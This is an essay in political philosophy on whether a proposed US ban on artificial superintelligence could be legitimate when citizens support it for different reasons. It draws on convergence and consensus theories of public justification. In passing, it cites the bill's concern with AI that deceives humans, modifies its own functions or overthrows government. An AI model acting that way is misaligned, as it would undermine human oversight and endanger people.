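# Can AI restrictions be legitimate when citizens accept them for different reasons?

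## When a coercive AI law is legitimate

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would outlaw AI systems more capable than humans. It would also halt work on the most advanced systems below that level until the federal government has safety rules for them. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. People who want such restrictions have different reasons. Some fear for humanity's long-run survival, some fear for their jobs or for national security, some object on religious grounds, and others think that a technology nobody understands well should wait. Political philosophers ask whether a law can rightly bind all of these people, along with those who want no restriction, and they call this a question of public justification. To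 justify a law publicly is to show that each citizen subject to it has sufficient reason to accept it.

### What the Act would forbid

The Act combines a ban, a pause and a system of federal review. The ban permanently prohibits developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' definition, reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar wrote before introducing the bill, had defined it as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only equals a competent professional in most fields would fall under the earlier wording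 but could fall outside the later one, and supporters of a ban do not all want the same threshold. The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

The bill's pause would stop work on AI systems whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. European Union lawmakers use the same threshold to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, so the pause would cover the leading developers' new models but not most smaller ones. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules and a process for reviewing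 models.

After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans to the department for review before building an advanced system, and get its final approval before releasing it to the public. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from AI.

Anyone who violates or tries to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Some individuals would also be banned from the industry for ten years. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison assumes something many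 people dispute, because hardly anyone thinks a private citizen should be free to build a bomb, but plenty of informed people think a more capable AI system would be good to have.

Both bills are still in committee, and neither has become law. When the sponsors presented the Act, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but also reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed it. Landes reports that the Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) recounts that on 2 December Sanders demanded the pause and the ban on the Senate floor and called AI a "national emergency". Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January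 2027, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the Act that year.

### Why a majority or a good result is not enough

A law is coercive when the state backs it with force or the threat of force, so that people must comply or suffer a penalty whether or not they agree. A researcher who shelves a project because it could send her to prison for 20 years has lost an option, even if no prosecutor ever brings a case. The ban would remove that option permanently, the pause would remove it temporarily, and federal review would make it depend on an official's consent. A voluntary commitment is not coercive, because a company that makes one binds only itself and not its competitors. In the week of Sanders's speech, for example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the firm would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

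Legitimacy has a sociological sense and a moral sense. In the sociological sense a law is legitimate to the extent that people in fact accept it and the authority of those who made it, which is something that pollsters can measure. In the moral sense it is legitimate if the state may permissibly impose it by force. Sanders was appealing to something like the sociological sense when he told the Senate that voters had responded well to policies against the advance of AI "in every part of this country". The evidence for that is thinner than it sounds. Local voters did pass about 33 restrictive measures on data centers in the midterms, but Landes points out that the concerns behind them were mostly utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Suppose, though, that three quarters of Americans did support the Act. It would still be an open question whether they may send the others to prison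 under it. That is the moral question, and "legitimacy" from here on means the moral kind. (A legitimate law can still be an unwise one. Legitimacy concerns the right to impose a law, and a legislature can have that right and use it badly.)

A majority vote does not settle whether a coercive AI law is legitimate. A vote determines who gets to decide, but it doesn't give the people who lost a reason to go along, and majorities have persecuted minorities through regular procedures. Some democratic theorists reply that a fair vote is itself reason enough, since the losers had an equal say and somebody has to decide. This seems right for the route of a road or the price of a fishing licence, but it is much less satisfying when the loser faces two decades in prison for research that she believes, after careful thought, would save lives.

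The appeal to good results is harder to dismiss for this law than for most. Sanders argues that the creators of AI themselves see a significant chance that it will eliminate the species, and if they are right, it is natural to wonder how much one researcher's objection should count. But people disagree about what the results will be, and so do the Act's own supporters. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (he was using the word as a new name for AI in general), and he has said that whoever wins the race for it wins outright. Each camp can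 therefore claim that too much depends on the outcome for dissent to count. If an expected good outcome were enough to justify force, whichever camp held power could use force against the other because of a forecast that the other saw no reason to believe.

Some of this disagreement comes from ignorance or self-interest, and better information or different incentives might end it. Some of it would probably survive any amount of honest discussion. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), which set the terms of this debate, the American philosopher John Rawls called this reasonable pluralism, meaning lasting disagreement about religion, morality and the good life among people who reason well and in good faith. He traced it to ordinary difficulties: evidence is complex and conflicting, people who agree on what matters still weigh it differently, and their different life experiences shape how they weigh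 it. In the case of superintelligence, two people who have read all the same papers can still disagree about how much danger to people now alive is worth accepting for cures that might come sooner, or about whether making a mind greater than the human one trespasses on something sacred.

### The public justification principle

If reasonable people will go on disagreeing, and if they are free and equal, then none of them has a natural right to impose her convictions on the rest. Public reason liberalism, which Billingham, in *Consensus, Convergence, Restraint, and Religion*, calls the dominant theory of legitimacy in liberal political philosophy, starts from this thought and places a condition on coercive laws. Billingham takes his statement of it from the philosopher Kevin Vallier. In slightly different words:

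A coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has a sufficient reason to endorse it, though that reason may differ from person to person.

"Only if" makes the condition necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient. A law could meet it and still be illegitimate because, say, Congress had no constitutional power to pass it. "Every" rules out adding up gains and losses across people. If 300 million Americans have excellent reasons to accept the Act and one has none, the condition fails.

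A reason to accept a law is "sufficient" only if the rest of what a person believes doesn't outweigh it. Suppose a translator expects the next generation of AI models to end her career. That gives her a reason to want the pause. But if her son has a disease that she thinks advanced AI will help to cure, and the cure matters more to her than her career, her fear for her job is not a sufficient reason. Having a sufficient reason is also different from consenting. Someone might have sufficient reason to accept the Act without ever having heard of it, or even after telling a pollster that she opposed it.

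The theory's two main schools disagree about whether the reason $R_i$ can vary from one person to the next. Convergence theorists say it can, while consensus theorists want reasons that all citizens share or can share.

The public $P$ consists of the citizens of one political community, here the United States. The Act would also commit the country to seeking international agreements and to using export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. What Americans owe to people abroad when they do so is a separate matter. The members of $P$ are individual people, because a company has no convictions of its own. An objection to dissolving a company therefore has to come from the people who own it, work for it or depend on its products.

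### Whose reasons count: moderate idealization

Taken literally, the principle would mean that a law could be illegitimate just because someone had misread it. The principle's defenders therefore consider the reasons citizens would have after some correction. Billingham describes Vallier's version as moderate idealization, in which the theorist corrects people's gross errors of reasoning and gives them adequate information without changing their basic beliefs and values.

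The manager of a rural clinic might oppose the Act because she has heard that it would shut down all AI, including the software that helps her staff read X-rays. She is mistaken, because such a narrow program takes far less than 10^25 operations to train and nobody would call it superintelligent. Correcting the mistake removes her objection, and the theorist then asks what the rest of her convictions give her reason to accept. She might also object that the state has no business telling peaceful people what they may investigate. This second objection comes from her basic moral outlook rather than a factual mistake, so moderate idealization leaves it in place.

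The same correction can take reasons away from the Act's supporters. A man who backs the Act because a nearby data center has raised his electricity bill may find, once he knows what it contains, that he has no reason to want it. The sponsors' summary includes nothing about where data centers are built or the price of power. Some of a broad coalition's support for a restriction may well rest on such mistakes, and on the public justification view that support does nothing to make the restriction legitimate.

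"Adequate" information is unusually hard to define for AI. Under *radical* idealization, which credits citizens with full information and perfect rationality, the clinic manager would know whether engineers can keep a superintelligent system under control. But nobody knows that, so nobody can work out what she would accept if she did. Moderate idealization avoids this problem by crediting citizens only with roughly what a well-informed person could know today. But experts disagree, so citizens idealized in this way will disagree too. If a safety researcher and a software engineer at two leading laboratories differ over how likely catastrophe is, a theorist can't treat one estimate as the adequate information and correct everyone who holds the other.

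### Philosophers who reject the principle

Some philosophers reject this whole approach. David Enoch argues in *Against Public Reason* (2015) that it misdescribes what people do when they act on their beliefs. A senator who votes for the Act because superintelligence would kill people is relying on the danger, not on the fact that she believes in it, so she isn't ranking her opinion above anyone else's merely because it is hers. Enoch also objects to idealization. The principle is appealing because it respects the actual dissenter, yet its defenders replace him with an improved version who agrees. An engineer imprisoned under the law may find little comfort in knowing that a better-informed version of himself would have endorsed it. Steven Wall argues in *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002) that if the principle has to pass its own test, it fails, because reasonable people reject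 it. Defenders can answer that the test is for coercive laws and the principle is not a law. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain why citizens are owed a justification for each law and none for the rule that decides which laws are permissible. Enoch's point about idealization seems harder to meet, because keeping the idealization moderate shrinks the gap between the real engineer and the improved one without closing it.

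Arguments on this subject rarely change anyone's mind. Billingham finds a stalemate in the related dispute over religion in politics, where most critics never believed that fair cooperation requires laws that all citizens have reason to accept, and those who do believe it can admit its drawbacks without giving it up.

If Enoch and Wall are right, the variety of reasons behind the Act does not directly affect whether it is legitimate. Its legitimacy would depend on whether the danger is real, whether the three rules would reduce it without sacrificing too much, and perhaps whether Congress had passed them by a fair procedure. The state could then be entitled to impose the ban on people who had no sufficient reason to accept it. It could also be wrong to impose a ban that every citizen had reason to accept, if superintelligence would in fact have been safe and enormously useful. Agreement for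 different reasons would still have practical value, because people who accept a law for their own reasons are more likely to obey it and less likely to vote to repeal it, but that is legitimacy in the sociological sense. Any verdict on the Act that rests on public justification therefore depends on the claim, which Enoch and Wall deny, that citizens owe one another reasons for the force they use.

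## Agreement on a law for different reasons

If citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they impose, the next question is whether everyone must have the same reasons. Most philosophers who accept the public justification principle hold the consensus view, that they must. A minority, led by Kevin Vallier and the late Gerald Gaus, defend the convergence view, that people can have quite different reasons.

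### What convergence requires

In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Billingham gives the example of a law that three groups accept, though no single reason persuades all of them. Utilitarians accept it because it increases overall welfare, Christians because it agrees with the Bible, and followers of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon because it passes his test that no one could reasonably reject it.

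The difference between the two views comes down to word order. Let $S(i,R,L)$ mean that $R$ is a sufficient reason for citizen $i$ to endorse law $L$. Then:

$$\text{Consensus:}\quad \exists R\;\forall i\;\; S(i,R,L)$$

$$\text{Convergence:}\quad \forall i\;\exists R\;\; S(i,R,L)$$

Consensus requires a reason, or set of reasons, that is sufficient for every citizen, while convergence requires only that each citizen have a sufficient reason, which may differ from other citizens' reasons. If every citizen had reason to accept the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to stay alive, the Act would satisfy both. If a union member had reason to accept it only to protect her wages, and a Baptist minister only because of what he reads in Genesis, it could satisfy only convergence.

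Van Schoelandt's *Convergence in the Political Liberal Community* (2019) explains that in Gaus's version of convergence, from *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), a citizen only has to find a law better than having no binding rule on the matter, even if she would prefer a different law. Someone who would have preferred a five-year pause can therefore have sufficient reason to accept a permanent ban. Citizens also don't have to know each other's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* compares convergence to trading apples for bananas, which leaves both people better off by their own standards even if neither knows why the other wanted the fruit.

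Most convergence theorists count only intelligible reasons, which other people can see as reasons for the person who holds them, given that person's own standards. An atheist can follow how the minister gets from his scripture to his objection, even though she thinks the scripture is false. She couldn't follow the reasoning of a man who wants the Act passed because he dislikes the number 10,538. Many consensus theorists ask for accessible reasons, which others can assess as good by standards everyone shares, even if they reject the reasons themselves. A forecast that AI will raise unemployment is accessible because economists who doubt it still agree roughly on how to test it. The strictest consensus theorists want reasons that each citizen can also hold as her own, such as not wanting to be killed.

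Convergence theorists also look for agreement on specific rules rather than general principles. Sudarshan's *Verbal Agreements and the Pressure of Instability against the Convergence Conception* reports two reasons for this. People with limited powers of reasoning are unlikely to converge on anything very general, and a rule must be specific for people to notice when someone breaks it. The Act's limit on training operations is specific in this way, while a ban on systems that can deceive humans is much less so.

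### The argument for convergence

The argument starts from the premise, which consensus theorists also accept, that respecting people as free and equal requires anyone who coerces them to be able to justify that coercion to them.

The next premise is about what it takes to justify something to a particular person. Convergence theorists think this depends on what she already believes and values, once the theorist has corrected her plain mistakes. Billingham imagines Charles, who accepts the authority of the Torah, and Deborah, who doesn't. Deborah sees nothing wrong with eating pork, but she can see that Charles has a reason not to eat it. She thinks that he starts from a false premise, not that he reasons badly. (In the same way, Aristotle had good grounds for believing that the sun went round the earth.)

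Steven Wall holds instead that everyone in the same circumstances has the same reasons, which are those a fully informed and flawless reasoner would recognise. Billingham objects that a legislator could then justify a law to a dissenter just by being convinced, on good grounds, that the law is right and that a perfectly rational version of the dissenter would agree. On Wall's view, a senator who was certain that superintelligence would kill everyone would owe no further justification to the engineer who doubts it. Billingham's objection seems right, at least for anyone who already thinks that citizens owe each other reasons.

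Vallier and others extend reasonable pluralism with a third premise, arguing that people who reason well disagree about the standards for judging reasons as well as the reasons themselves. They disagree, for instance, about whether a sacred text is evidence of anything, or how seriously to take an expert's hunch about a technology that doesn't exist yet. They will therefore often have different sufficient reasons for accepting a law, and no neutral standard would reconcile those reasons.

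If each person has her own sufficient reason to accept a law, the law respects all of them in the way that the public justification principle demands. Billingham thinks that many philosophers have missed this because of a fallacy. They infer from "every citizen must have a reason that she can accept" that "there must be a reason that every citizen can accept". This doesn't follow, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother. Consensus theorists, who require shared reasons, can still defend that requirement on other grounds, such as sincerity between citizens, but they can't derive it from the principle.

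Gaus and Vallier argued in 2009 that religious reasons can help to justify a law to religious people while other reasons justify it to everyone else. Consensus theorists, by contrast, usually hold that citizens must offer public reasons for the laws they advocate. They also usually impose a duty of restraint, which forbids citizens to support a law if their only reasons for it are non-public. Suppose a Pentecostal nurse wants the Act because she believes that only God may make a mind greater than ours, and no other argument for it convinces her. The duty of restraint would keep her from supporting it. In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010), Vallier argues that the consensus requirement discriminates against many communities of faith. His later book, *Liberal Politics and Public Faith*, tests any account of which reasons count by whether it respects personal integrity and reasonable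 pluralism. Under convergence, the nurse may campaign for the Act on religious grounds. At most, she should not support a law that she knows cannot be justified to others and that her support would help to pass.

Billingham weakens this appeal to integrity by replying that consensus theorists can drop the duty of restraint on the same grounds. They could let the nurse say whatever she likes and still hold that only a shared reason can make the law legitimate. Her faith would then play no part in justifying the law, even to her. This may slight her, but much less than telling her to keep quiet would.

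The appeal to pluralism has more force, and Sudarshan explains why. He distinguishes shallow disagreements, in which people recognise the same considerations but weigh them differently, from deep ones, in which they disagree about what counts as a consideration at all. In his example, Elizabeth wants the state to nationalise key industries because she thinks justice is about benefiting everyone materially, and Bryan opposes it because he thinks justice is about natural rights to property. Each thinks the other's reason is irrelevant. They might still agree that a government may nationalise a company only by buying its shares at the market price. Bryan would accept the rule because it protects owners, and Elizabeth because it leaves the government a way to benefit the public.

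At least one disagreement about superintelligence looks deep in this sense. The nurse thinks that making a greater mind would be wrong even if it were safe and useful, while a utilitarian thinks that only safety and usefulness matter. If some citizens share no reason strong enough to settle such a matter, consensus theorists cannot justify any rule on it to all of them, but convergence theorists might still be able to.

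### The consensus view in Rawls and Quong

John Rawls applied the requirement of public justification only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, meaning basic rights and liberties and the main terms of economic and social life. He thought citizens should settle these by public reasons, which come from ideas such as freedom, equality and fair cooperation that people of any reasonable faith or philosophy can accept as citizens. They may also bring religious reasons into the debate if they offer sufficient public reasons as well. It isn't clear how much of the Act this requirement covers. A prison term for research arguably touches basic liberties, but the duty to submit development plans to a department looks more like ordinary regulation.

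Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who has defended a stricter version of the consensus view, argues that if coercion needs a justification, every coercive law needs one, not only the constitution. He also narrows the group to whom the state owes this justification to an idealized body of reasonable citizens who already accept the basic ideals of a liberal democracy. The purpose of the justification is to make those ideals fit together. Gaus, by contrast, wanted to justify laws to actual people, after only a moderate correction of their beliefs.

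The Act might be easier to justify on a consensus view than the variety of its supporters suggests. Lists of shared political values tend to include security or public safety, so a consensus theorist could defend the Act as a protection of human life and ignore the other reasons people have given for it. The nurse's theology would then be irrelevant, as would any theological objection to the Act.

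Van Schoelandt points out that people can reason entirely from shared values and still arrive at a law that some of them find unacceptable. A senator and an engineer may both care about saving lives, but the senator concludes that the Act will save them, while the engineer concludes that it will delay cures and so cause more deaths than it prevents. Some consensus theorists restrict only the reasons people use in deliberation, so on their view the senator does nothing wrong in voting to imprison the engineer. The convergence view requires that the engineer have sufficient reason to accept the law once all her objections are counted. Schultz-Bergin notes that convergence theorists therefore admit more reasons against a law (called defeaters) as well as more reasons for it.

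### Four kinds of agreement that resemble convergence

People with different motives often agree, but most of these agreements are not convergence justifications. The table compares convergence with four other kinds of agreement that people often confuse with it.

| Kind of agreement | Who must agree | On what | What its defenders claim for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Every citizen must have sufficient reason, whether or not she has said so | A particular law | Legitimacy |
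| Overlapping consensus | All reasonable citizens | One political conception of justice | Legitimacy, and stability for moral reasons |
| Incompletely theorized agreement | The people who have to decide together | A particular rule or result | A workable decision and some stability |
| Modus vivendi | The parties strong enough to upset the arrangement | The terms of a truce | Stability, while the balance of power lasts |
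| Vote trading | Enough legislators to pass the bills | A package of bills | Passage of the bills |

Rawls's idea of overlapping consensus comes closest to convergence. A Catholic bishop believes that people are equal because God made them in his image, and a secular humanist because they can all suffer and reason. Both therefore have grounds for the same political conception, in which citizens are free and equal and the state protects their lives and liberties. When they debate the Act, they appeal to that conception and not to God or suffering, so their different reasons support the law only indirectly. Convergence theorists let the bishop and the humanist judge the Act directly, each from everything he believes.

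Rawls thus used shared reasons at one stage of his theory and unshared ones at another. His successors have tended to keep only one of these, with Quong keeping the shared conception of justice and Gaus the support for different reasons. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, Gaus argues that reasonable people disagree about most political questions and agree only on a few highly abstract matters. If he is right, the bishop and the humanist could agree perfectly on their conception of justice and still be unable to work out from it whether to ban superintelligence.

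The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" in the 1990s for cases in which people agree on a rule or result without agreeing on the principle behind it. Judges often do this, and so did the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A committee might agree to make AI companies report their largest training runs, for example, even though one member is worried about extinction and another about surveillance. They might leave the statement of purpose out of the bill to avoid arguing about it. The decision may well be sensible, but only the committee has agreed to it. For a convergence justification, a company's engineers and customers would also need sufficient reason to accept the duty.

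A modus vivendi is a truce. Rawls's example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and put up with the other only because it couldn't win. Suppose that senators who want a permanent ban on superintelligence and senators who want no federal rule at all are evenly matched. They settle on a one-year pause, which each side intends to abandon as soon as an election gives it the votes. Each side's reason to accept the pause is its opponents' strength, so it would lose that reason if its opponents weakened. A few theorists in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes try to derive legitimacy from bargains between self-interested people, but most public reason liberals think that an arrangement resting on power alone is at best stable, not legitimate.

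Convergence can also break down when people's circumstances change. If the union member finds a career that AI doesn't threaten, she may lose her only reason to accept the Act, and its justification lapses even if nobody's power has changed. Gaus and Vallier regard this as a strength, because they think a law should lose its authority when people no longer have reason to accept it. Sudarshan considers it a weakness. He argues that when Bryan and Elizabeth agree that "justice requires" a fair share price, they mean different things by the phrase, so their agreement is "merely verbal" and a change of circumstances can easily undo it.

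Legislators trade votes when each supports a bill she has no interest in to get support for one she wants. A senator from Iowa might vote for the Act in return for votes on a corn subsidy. Her vote would not be evidence that she, or anyone in Iowa, has reason to accept a ban on superintelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists bargaining among the ways to reach a public justification, and a trade of apples for bananas is also a bargain. But that trade binds only the people who make it, whereas senators trade votes on laws that bind everyone. Gaus also held that laws need separate justifications unless they interact strongly, so a corn subsidy can't make up for a citizen's objection to the Act. Pay and retraining for researchers whose projects the Act would end might make up for their objections, because they change how the Act affects those researchers.

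### Stix and Maas on cooperation between AI researchers

In AI policy, the best-known proposal of this kind is an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas (2021) wrote *Bridging the Gap* about a split among researchers who study AI ethics and regulation. Some worked on harms that were already visible, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while others worked on the dangers of much more advanced systems, up to the loss of humanity's future. Stix and Maas thought the two groups were wasting influence by treating each other as rivals for policymakers' attention, and that they might have only a short time to shape AI policy.

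Stix and Maas support this with three episodes from other technologies. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on common standards for work with recombinant DNA, and their openness encouraged an informed public debate. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Three chosen cases can't establish much about how influence works. Stix and Maas claim only that division "may have" hurt the nanotechnologists, and they acknowledge assuming that a united community has more influence.

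Stix and Maas conclude that people often exaggerate what divides the two groups. Today's harms can make a society more vulnerable to later ones, for example, and some present policies will still be useful when the technology has changed. Where disagreement remains, the groups can agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. Stix and Maas suggest norms for publishing research that others might misuse, international rules on military AI, and measures against AI-generated disinformation. They also suggest limits on technology that lets authorities shape what citizens see and want. One researcher might support such limits because of what companies and governments do with personal data now, while another might fear that a future regime could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

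Such an agreement makes sense only if the parties share a practical problem that needs urgent attention and their underlying disagreement is intractable, either because nothing is likely to resolve it soon or because there is no time to work through it. Stix and Maas admit that both conditions are matters of judgment, and that someone could deny that AI is urgent enough.

Stix and Maas also concede that an agreement that skips the reasons can be brittle, because nobody knows in advance which new question will split the parties. They call such an agreement a stopgap, and a premature one might cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer a different policy. An agreement can also be too vague to be worth having. If the parties agree only that developers should act responsibly, rather than on particular safety tests for certifying a product, they have stopped discussing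 their principles without getting a policy in return, which Stix and Maas regard as the worst of both worlds.

This is sensible advice for researchers, but an argument for cooperating doesn't by itself justify coercing anyone under the Act, even though Stix and Maas count legislation as part of AI policy. A researcher can leave a common campaign when it stops serving her purposes, and if she never joins, the others can carry on without her. The biologists at Asilomar set standards for their own laboratories. An engineer who faces prison under the Act can't opt out. She may also belong to neither of the groups that made the agreement, and may want less control over AI, whereas both groups wanted more.

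Urgency gives two groups of researchers a good reason to put off an argument with each other, but it doesn't give the engineer a reason to accept a ban if she has considered the evidence and doesn't believe the matter is urgent. The problem is that the two groups can agree without anyone having asked what reasons the rest of the public has. The researchers' silence about their own motives matters less, since citizens can have sufficient reasons that nobody has announced. The agreement is still useful for finding rules that people with very different concerns might accept, but someone then has to work out whether the engineer has reason to accept them too.

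## The reasons five kinds of citizen have for restricting AI

People who want to restrict AI give reasons of at least five kinds: longtermist, religious, labor, security and precautionary. Each depends on some claims about what matters and some claims about the world. A convergence theorist has to ask whether those claims survive the correction of plain mistakes, and whether the reason then outweighs whatever else the citizen believes and wants. (Many people hold several of these reasons at once, so the citizens described here are simplified.)

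### The long future and the wish to stay alive

Longtermists hold that people who might live in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be so many of them that protecting their future should be one of our main moral concerns. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill set out the general view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to particular dangers in *The Precipice* (2020), and estimated about a one in ten chance that AI will destroy humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years.

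Extinction would prevent all of those future lives. A lasting loss of control could be nearly as bad even if people survived, since whatever system held power could permanently keep humanity from the future it would have chosen. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and ten billion people live in each century, there will be $10^{17}$ future people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten million would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. So a longtermist can support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act even if she thinks catastrophe is unlikely, provided she thinks the Act would make it a little less probable and wouldn't raise some other risk to the future by as much.

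Most people who are afraid of superintelligence probably don't reason like this. A retired bus driver may want the Act because she doesn't want to be killed, or to see her grandchildren killed. Others can share her reason more easily because it doesn't require any view about people who don't exist yet. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favor of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Someone who agrees with him will see no loss when a future person never exists, but can still understand why the bus driver wants to live.

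The two reasons can also favor opposite policies, as two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom show. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) calculates that a utilitarian who counts future people should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of people now alive. Since they will die of age or disease unless medicine improves enormously, it argues that they should often accept a high chance of catastrophe to get superintelligence sooner. The bus driver can refuse that gamble, because she would rather keep the twenty years she expects and because her grandchildren have more to lose than she does. But her reason for wanting a pause depends on how much she hopes to gain from AI in her own lifetime, while a longtermist's hardly does.

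Longtermists have more trouble with a ban that never ends. Let $V$ be the value of the future if humanity eventually builds superintelligence safely, and $f$ the fraction of that value it would reach without ever building it. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe that remains after all the safety research that a long pause allows, and count a catastrophe as worth nothing. Pausing and then building is worth $(1-r)V$ in expectation, and never building is worth $fV$, so a permanent ban is better only if

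$$f > 1-r.$$

A longtermist who thinks that humanity would reach only a tenth of its potential without superintelligence should therefore prefer a permanent ban only if she expects the remaining risk to be above 90%. If she thinks humanity could reach 95% of its potential without superintelligence, a remaining risk above 5% is enough for her to prefer the ban. Bostrom gave longtermists a reason to worry about the first possibility in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he counted permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction.

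So a longtermist has sufficient reason to accept the Act's pause if she believes it would work. Whether she can accept the whole Act depends partly on how permanent she thinks the ban would be. Congress can repeal any statute, so she might regard the ban as a long pause that a later generation could end. But she might also worry that the agencies and treaties needed to enforce it would make repeal very hard.

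### Religious reasons

The most authoritative recent religious statement on AI is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole Church. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican issued it ten days later. *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labor, defended workers' right to a living wage and to form associations. Leo XIV writes about human dignity, work, and political action to slow AI down.

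Catholic teaching had already supplied the premises for an argument of this kind. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican offices, says that a person's worth comes from being created in God's image and doesn't depend on skill or achievement. A machine that outperforms people therefore doesn't reduce their worth, but a society that ranks people by performance might forget this. John Paul II had written in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that work is for the person and not the person for work. On this view people develop through working, so an economy that paid everyone to do nothing would still deprive them of a way to develop.

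A Catholic who accepts these premises can support restricting AI without forecasting extinction. She has to believe that companies left to compete will sacrifice people to output, and that governments can slow them down. But the premises don't settle whether $10^{25}$ operations is the right limit. The Church largely leaves citizens to judge how its moral principles apply to particular laws, and they can disagree in good conscience. The director of a Catholic hospital might accept the teaching on dignity and work and still oppose the pause, because healing the sick is also a duty. She has a weighty reason for restriction, but whether it is sufficient depends on how much she expects the restriction to harm her patients.

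Evangelicals have made a narrower case. *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) is a letter to President Trump published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for AI regulation for years. The letter's signers include Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. They want AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also write that they don't want the AI revolution to slow down and that the United States must win the race.

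Anyone who holds all of these views has a reason to accept the Act's ban and a reason to reject its pause. The reason for the ban is only partly theological. The signers mention the spiritual implications of an intelligence greater than ours, and claim that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where nobody needs to work, but they object specifically to machines that nobody can control. If engineers learned to control such machines, the signers would lose much of their reason for a ban, but the nurse who believes that only God may make a greater mind would keep all of hers.

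Other Protestants may find the fear of extinction hard to accept. The Southern Baptist Convention (2023) resolved to engage with AI with "eschatological hope", which means confidence in how God will bring history to its end. A Baptist with that confidence may doubt that God would let AI end human history early, but she could still want laws against AI that degrades people.

Some Jewish leaders have joined evangelicals in opposing superintelligence. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* describes a statement that members of both faiths signed in Rome in October 2025. The signers believe that God formed all people in his image, and conclude from this that nobody should develop superintelligence until "we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public".

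Haredi rabbis, who lead strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, object to the use of AI more than to its power. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* reports on a meeting of more than a dozen of them in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January 2026. One Haredi leader told Keene that every Jew has a soul with a spark of God in it, and that two people studying together connect those sparks, which a machine can't do. The rabbis also value the toil of studying Torah for its own sake, so for them a chatbot that produces a commentary on demand removes part of what makes the study holy. Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, quoted in Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), warns that people who ascribe a soul to AI risk turning a tool into an idol.

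These are sufficient reasons for a Haredi Jew not to study with a chatbot, but they don't obviously support a federal law. The Lakewood rabbis planned a communal fast and technical measures to keep AI texting services off their followers' phones, neither of which involves the state. A man who thinks AI spoils Torah study needs a further reason to endorse imprisoning a stranger for training a model. The nurse's belief supports the Act more directly, because she thinks it is wrong for anyone to make a greater mind, whether or not they share her faith.

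### Jobs, bargaining power and the value of work

The AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions with nearly 15 million members, published its first full set of principles on AI in October 2025. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reports that the federation warned of the heavy job losses that many AI leaders have themselves predicted. Dario Amodei, for instance, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

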